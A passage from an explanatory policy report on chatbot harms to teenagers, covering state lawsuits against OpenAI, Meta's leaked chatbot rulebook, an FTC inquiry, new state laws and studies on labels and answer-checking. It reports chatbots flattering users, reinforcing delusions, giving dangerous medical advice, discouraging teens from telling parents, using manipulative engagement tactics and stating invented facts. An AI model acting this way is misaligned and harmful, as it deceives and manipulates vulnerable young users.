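The states say that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it imitate compassion to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Arizona also says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The Raine complaint includes a similar message, but supporting this as a general claim about ChatGPT would require a count of how often such messages occur.

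OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a reprint from the newsletter Platformer, includes a fuller version of the statement. It lists break reminders among the protections, though Common Sense Media's testers had seen these reminders only in very long chats.

These suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, so the states mainly have to show that OpenAI misled the public about safety, not that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A victory would establish that the company's claims were deceptive, but it might not show how much harm the product does.

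More states sued in November. California's attorney general accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Fourteen months earlier, he had said he was "encouraged" by the company's response to a suit over a teenager's suicide (Bloomberg Government, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026) reported Oregon's suit on 17 November. Including Florida, at least eleven states are now suing, and no court appears to have ruled on the facts in any of these cases.

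An earlier letter may matter if the cases reach trial, because the companies that received it will struggle to argue that they didn't know about the problem. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies, OpenAI and other AI companies to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

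### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Reporters have obtained more revealing documents from Meta than the lawsuits have so far produced from OpenAI. In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should accept in a chatbot's replies. Most of the outcry concerned children. BABL AI's *California AG to AI Industry* cites a letter in which attorneys general noted that the documents permitted chatbots to flirt with children as young as eight. Meta confirmed that the rulebook was genuine, called those passages mistaken and said it had removed them.

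The rules on false statements attracted less attention. According to Reuters, they allowed a chatbot to write an untrue story about a public figure as long as it added that the story was untrue. In another example, the chatbot could tell someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer. The rulebook described this claim as wrong but allowed it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

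That sentence shows that people at Meta had considered a confident, dangerous falsehood and decided not to forbid it. It doesn't show that Meta wanted false answers, since the rulebook set a minimum and noted that an acceptable reply was not necessarily a good one. A reviewer who applied Meta's rule would have let such an error through, much like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Business Insider reported in July 2025, based on another set of leaked documents, that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first to follow up on earlier conversations. The stated aim was to "improve re-engagement and user retention", as quoted in *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Meta said that a chatbot would follow up only if the user had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and would stop if the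 user ignored the first follow-up. It presented the feature as a way to continue conversations that people had found interesting.

The limits would prevent endless pestering, but a lonely teenager could easily send five messages in one evening. Meta's documents are rare direct evidence of intent, because they list bringing users back as the purpose of the messages. They don't show whether the messages worked or how many minors received them.

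### The federal inquiry

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Google's owner Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children and teenagers, and how they design and approve characters. Companies must reply to such orders, which the agency can use to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

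The commission does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Its staff took almost four years to report on similar orders to social media companies, so the answers about chatbots may describe products that no longer exist by the time anyone outside the commission reads them. The answers could still be valuable because the commission asked every company the same questions, which should make it possible to compare companies in a way that no single lawsuit allows.

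### Severe cases and ordinary users

Court records include outcomes that experiments will never produce, and they sometimes contain months of conversation instead of 15 minutes. But lawyers choose the worst cases, and families whose child came to no harm don't sue, so readers can't tell from a hundred lawsuits whether a product endangers one teenager in a thousand or one in a million.

Companies can estimate rates from their own records. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share showed signs of unusual emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI did not give separate figures for minors, and it used its own definitions and software to identify these conversations.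 The first figure does not show how many people became distressed because of ChatGPT.

Even a complete chat log does not settle whether the chatbot caused harm. A log can show that a boy's messages grew darker as he used the chatbot more, but depression could explain both. To determine what the chatbot contributed, a court would have to judge what he would have done without it, using evidence from his family, his doctors and his earlier life. A civil jury needs to find only that the chatbot more likely than not played a substantial part. A jury could reasonably find this about one teenager, but its verdict would be almost no evidence of how the product affects the millions of others who use it.

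## Laws, product rules and lessons meant to reduce the harm

Legislators, companies and schools are trying to prevent the kinds of harm that lead to lawsuits by interrupting long chats, barring chatbots from giving certain replies, keeping minors off them, or teaching minors to check what they read. The strictest laws have not yet taken effect, so most evidence on whether these measures work comes from small experiments.

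In the United States, the rules come from the states. Twelve had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California began with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and added a much stricter law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), on 10 September 2026. New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October. Washington's law, which the law firm Hunton summarises in *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, dates from earlier that year.

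| Law | Main duties begin | What it requires on prolonged use by minors | Can families sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours | Yes |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Hourly notices that the chatbot is not human, and measures against manipulation | Yes |
| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | No flattery, emotional appeals or claims of a personal relationship | No, the attorney general enforces it |
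| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 | By default, one hour per session, two hours a day and no notifications | Yes, if the child suffers actual harm |

Congress has not enacted a similar law. The House of Representatives passed a package of online child safety measures on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". On 30 November, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically required companies to test chatbots for harm to children.

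### Reminders and time limits

California's first law requires a companion chatbot to remind users whom the company knows to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law defines a companion chatbot as one capable of meeting a user's "social needs" and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what the program can do rather than how the company sells it, the law may also cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

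An earlier version of the law would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Neither provision is in the final law.

The law's three-hour interval between reminders is long compared with how much children use these chatbots. In Ofcom's tracking data, the average child who used Character.AI spent almost three hours on it in a whole month. Even in one sitting, that would fall just short of requiring a reminder. Washington will require a notice every hour for minors, but only to say that the chatbot is artificial.

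California's second law, named after Adam Raine, adds time limits for minors. By default, a session must end after an hour, and a minor can spend no more than two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. The daily limit is harder to avoid than the break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens, which seemed to restart with each new chat.

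The 13-year-old girl who opened PolyBuzz 32 times in one day would still have stayed within both limits, because her visits were short and added up to less than two hours. The same law requires push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, which might help a child like her more than the limits if alerts kept bringing her back.

SB 1119 may leave a gap in California's protections for minors. It deletes the 2025 law's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. The text sets no later date for the deletion, and most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. Unless another provision delays the deletion, California will not require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. Companies may keep the reminders anyway, since removing them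 for six months would be more trouble than leaving them on.

### What a label does to trust

An experiment in China suggests that some young people may relax when they know they are dealing with a machine. Legislators require chatbots to identify themselves partly because they expect young people to be more careful. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) recruited 60 pupils aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan province and randomly assigned them to see no labels, short labels or detailed ones.

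Each pupil looked at twelve social media items while a device tracked their eyes. Six showed an AI bot replying to someone's post, and six were news posts with an AI-generated picture. The short label on a picture read "Image is AI-generated". The detailed label also included a note that the AI had learned from a large number of images and a request that readers "carefully discern".

Compared with no label, the short label made pupils trust the bot more and want to interact with it more. On the news posts, it lowered trust. The detailed label made pupils less willing to share the news but had no clear effect on their trust in the bot. Chen and colleagues suggest that pupils are relaxed about AI in conversation and become sceptical when the credibility of information matters. They also think a simple label encourages conversation by removing uncertainty about who is replying.

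The study had only 54 usable questionnaires, fewer than 20 per group on average, and the researchers tested so many outcomes that a few could be statistically significant by chance. The pupils also looked at short exchanges rather than having their own. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, so American teenagers might react differently to the same label.

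Lower trust in the news posts was not necessarily an improvement either. All the pictures came from AI, but half of the stories were true, so the label didn't help pupils tell true stories from false ones. Similarly, readers could learn from a label that AI wrote a paragraph about a bridge, but not that Thomas Harlow never existed. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, have the same limitation.

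### Bans on manipulative replies

Washington's law is the clearest attempt to stop chatbots from manipulating minors into staying engaged. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives examples such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them. The law also bars chatbots from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

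This wording fits a companion that begs a user to stay, but it fits the girl's ghost story much less well, because a teaser can prolong a conversation without any emotional relationship. Teasers were the tactic that kept adults chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Hunton also lists general virtual assistants among the products the law excludes, although the scope of that exclusion is unclear.

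California's second law is more relevant to ordinary chatbots. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, claiming to have emotions, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Some of ChatGPT's replies to test accounts, such as "You don't have to stop talking to me", might be hard to defend under these rules. But a company that had taken reasonable measures would not automatically break the law if such a reply got through.

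New York's law has no such allowance. It bars companies from providing minors with twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including flattery, personal opinions, emotional appeals and suggestions of a personal relationship. It applies to almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that the terms are broad and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal.

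The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors in New York and one in 10,000 is flattering. If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, the company could owe up to $2.5 million a day. A court might count violations differently because the law bans design features, but a company that is unsure may make its chatbot very bland or refuse to serve minors.

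Two of New York's bans could also make children less safe. One prohibits chatbots from asking unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, it largely stopped asking questions when test accounts described a crisis, and this ban gives other companies a reason to make their chatbots do the same. The other prohibits a chatbot from using anything personal that the user said in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from considering that a boy had mentioned suicide the previous evening. California's restriction on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

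Only one of New York's twelve definitions mentions engagement. It covers replies that prioritize engagement over the chatbot's safety guardrails, so the offer of a ghost story would probably be allowed.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. They told companies not to design these services to replace social contact or make users dependent. They also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional company. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers general-purpose assistants as well as companions, but a regulator would have to connect a system's design to significant harm, and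 research on minors cannot yet establish that connection.

Experiments give some reason to expect bans on manipulative goodbyes to work. Adults who received a plain goodbye usually left, and the app Flourish already avoided the manipulative tactics. Nobody has measured whether a teenager who leaves one conversation sooner spends less time with chatbots overall.

### Keeping minors out

Character.AI limited minors' access before any law required it. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit those chats to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

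The change must have stopped these chats for many teenagers whom the company knew to be minors. Others could claim to be adults or use another chatbot. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. Its evidence is the popularity of apps that allow romantic or sexual role-play, which shows that alternatives exist but not how many teenagers moved to them. Ofcom's tracking can't measure that move either, because very few of the children it tracked used Character.AI.

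Losing access may have been a relief for some teenagers, because people who keep reinstalling an app can find it easier to stop when it no longer works. Others may have suddenly lost something they used for comfort. Teenagers reported both reactions to earlier changes on the site in the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied.

California's legislature had tried to impose a similar limit with *AB 1064* (2025), which would have prohibited companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it might lead to a total ban for minors. A year later he accepted a narrower ban. California will impose a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon.

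Any limit for minors requires a way to recognise them. Minors can easily enter a false date of birth. A company can also estimate age from what a user writes and when, but if most users are adults, such estimates will wrongly classify many adults as minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and a system classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. It will identify 90 minors and miss 10, but also classify 90 adults as minors. Half of the people it restricts will be adults, who may then have to prove their age.

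Proving one's age can mean giving an identity document to a company that already holds one's intimate conversations. New York tries to reduce this risk. Until the state issues more detailed rules, companies must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous. They generally have to delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards. Companies can rely on a user's own statement about her age only if she says she is a minor.

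California lets companies either request an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, with other methods as a fallback, or apply the children's protections to everyone. The second option avoids age checks for most users, but adults would also get the time limits unless the company knew they weren't children. Few companies are likely to choose this option for a product that adults use at work.

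### What the laws leave out about false answers

None of the four American laws imposes a general duty to give true answers. The Washington State Legislature recognised the issue in part in the findings of *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which mention that long conversations with chatbots may influence users' beliefs. But the law's main duties concern sexual content, self-harm, manipulation and what the chatbot claims to be.

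The laws cover a few kinds of falsehood. New York bars chatbots from implying that they have a professional relationship with a minor, which should rule out the chatbot therapists with invented licence numbers. California bars a chatbot from attempting to diagnose a child unless it is a regulated medical device. New York's ban on sycophancy might apply if the girl wrote that the Romans had built the bridge and the chatbot agreed to please her, but it would not cover Thomas Harlow, whom the chatbot invented without any encouragement from her.

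There are good reasons for this omission. A law that punished every false statement would make every current chatbot illegal and put courts in charge of deciding what is true. Legislators could more easily require companies to measure how often their chatbots answer children's questions wrongly, and publish the results. California's required risk assessment covers only foreseeable physical or financial harm and severe psychological harm, so it would include dangerous advice about drugs but not an invented engineer in a piece of homework.

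For now, false answers are mainly a matter of product design, and the available measures differ in how much they ask of the child.

**A general warning** that the chatbot can make mistakes leaves the girl with the most work, because it applies equally to every answer and she has to decide for herself which one to doubt. Nagashima and colleagues' experiment can't show whether such warnings help pupils catch errors, because its tutor made none.

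Wording that matches the model's confidence is more useful than doubt in every reply. For example, a chatbot would state the capital of France plainly but express uncertainty about who built a particular bridge. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to confidence helped adults tell right answers from wrong ones. Doubt in every reply had mixed effects on adult learners.

**Links to sources** let the girl confirm the claim if she opens them and they support it. Many teenagers don't often check, and the sources cited in Google's summaries don't always support what the summaries claim, so links can make an answer look better founded than it is. If a chatbot showed a link only when it had found a source, an answer about an obscure fact with no link would helpfully signal that it had found none.

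**Training that rewards abstaining** relies the least on the child's judgment. A chatbot might say it couldn't find the builder's name and suggest the town library, so the girl wouldn't need to notice anything suspicious. OpenAI's comparison of two models suggests that abstaining can prevent many errors with little loss of accuracy. The girl might go to the library, or she might ask another chatbot that would guess, which gives companies a commercial reason not to be the first to decline. No study has yet shown what children do when a chatbot tells them it doesn't know.

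### Lessons in checking answers

Schools can teach pupils to check what a chatbot tells them. A lesson that just makes pupils suspicious of everything will make them reject more wrong answers, so it can easily be mistaken for one that teaches them to check. Researchers therefore also have to measure how often pupils reject right answers.

| Share of answers that pupils accept | Before the lesson | After lesson A | After lesson B |
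|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 40% | 40% |

After either lesson, the share of wrong answers that pupils accept falls by 20 percentage points. If 95 of every 100 answers are right, pupils reject one more wrong answer per 100 after either lesson, but they also reject 19 more right answers after lesson A and only about two more after lesson B. The two lessons would score equally on a test that contained only wrong answers.

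Solyst and colleagues' workshop on ChatGPT had no comparison group, so it can't show which kind of lesson it was. Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford University tested a related skill in a controlled field study of 499 American high-school pupils, published in 2022. Some pupils had six lessons in lateral reading, which means leaving a website to look it up in other sources. They improved more at judging online sources than pupils who had their usual classes.

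The first step of lateral reading, finding out who runs a website, doesn't help much with a chatbot, which can be right about photosynthesis and wrong about a bridge in the same reply. The second step, checking other sources, still works, because a pupil can search for a name the chatbot gave, such as "Thomas Harlow", and notice that nobody else mentions him. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check, since both may have learned from the same pages.

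There is reason to worry that lesson A would make pupils doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. In experiments with adults in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, published in 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues found that common measures against misinformation, including media literacy advice, reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones. Those experiments used news rather than chatbot answers. A trial in schools should therefore use mostly correct chatbot answers, as pupils would get in real homework, and repeat the test some weeks later, when pupils no longer expect errors.

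### Parental tools or a duty of care

The main policy dispute is about who should be responsible for preventing harm. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective regulation. But it argues that legislators are copying measures from social media that don't work well there either. ITIF opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, legal time limits and what it calls scapegoating sycophancy. It favours parental controls, digital literacy education, more research, and specific rules on conversations about suicide.

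Ambrose proposes a "child flag" that parents can set once on a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is set. Companies would not need to collect documents, an advantage over most age checks. But the flag depends on parents knowing about it and using it, and Pew's survey suggests that some don't know their teenager uses chatbots.

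Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to test their products for these risks and publish the results, and families could sue if a company had been careless. The group argues that companies can drop voluntary promises when business requires it, and cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also believes OpenAI could probably have caught the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens under such a law. This is plausible, because outside testers found the problem with about 200 messages.

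A duty of care adapts to new products better than a list of banned replies, but it is less clear about what companies must do. Courts would have to decide case by case what a company should have foreseen, and that can take years. A company worried about lawsuits might also stop its chatbot from discussing any sensitive subject with teenagers, including ones they find hard to raise with an adult.

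Parental tools also have critics outside the industry. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. Ambrose considers the bill flawed but right to emphasise parents. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Parental oversight can protect a child, but it can also expose a teenager who is asking about abuse at home or about being gay. California's second law partly allows for this risk. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law's text is more flexible. A company that sees an imminent threat can instead connect the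 child directly to a crisis line, and it need not alert a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

Free expression is another difficulty, especially for New York. A rule against a chatbot's "personal opinions" restricts what it may write, and the courts have not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. Young people also have an interest in receiving information, regardless of who or what wrote it. A rule about notifications or session length is probably easier to defend because it does not depend on what the chatbot writes.

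Broad rules can also remove useful help. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version of New York's bill because it would have covered homework tutors, reading aids and accessibility tools. The final law exempts research and technical assistance tools that cannot discuss anything outside their purpose. Some specialised tutors may qualify, but a general-purpose assistant that helps with algebra does not, because it can also discuss unrelated topics.

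California's second law combines parts of both positions, and OpenAI supported it. Parents can adjust the limits, and companies must assess risks before a release and undergo independent audits. But the audit reports the attorney general receives stay confidential, and the first annual public summary is not due until 2028.

Ambrose also warns that conflicting state laws will make compliance harder without protecting children much better. That could well happen, since New York bans some things that California only tells companies to take reasonable measures against. New York's bans begin in January 2027 and California's time limits begin six months later, so for half a year teenagers in the two states will use many of the same chatbots under different rules. Researchers could compare the two groups, but they would need to start measuring before January.
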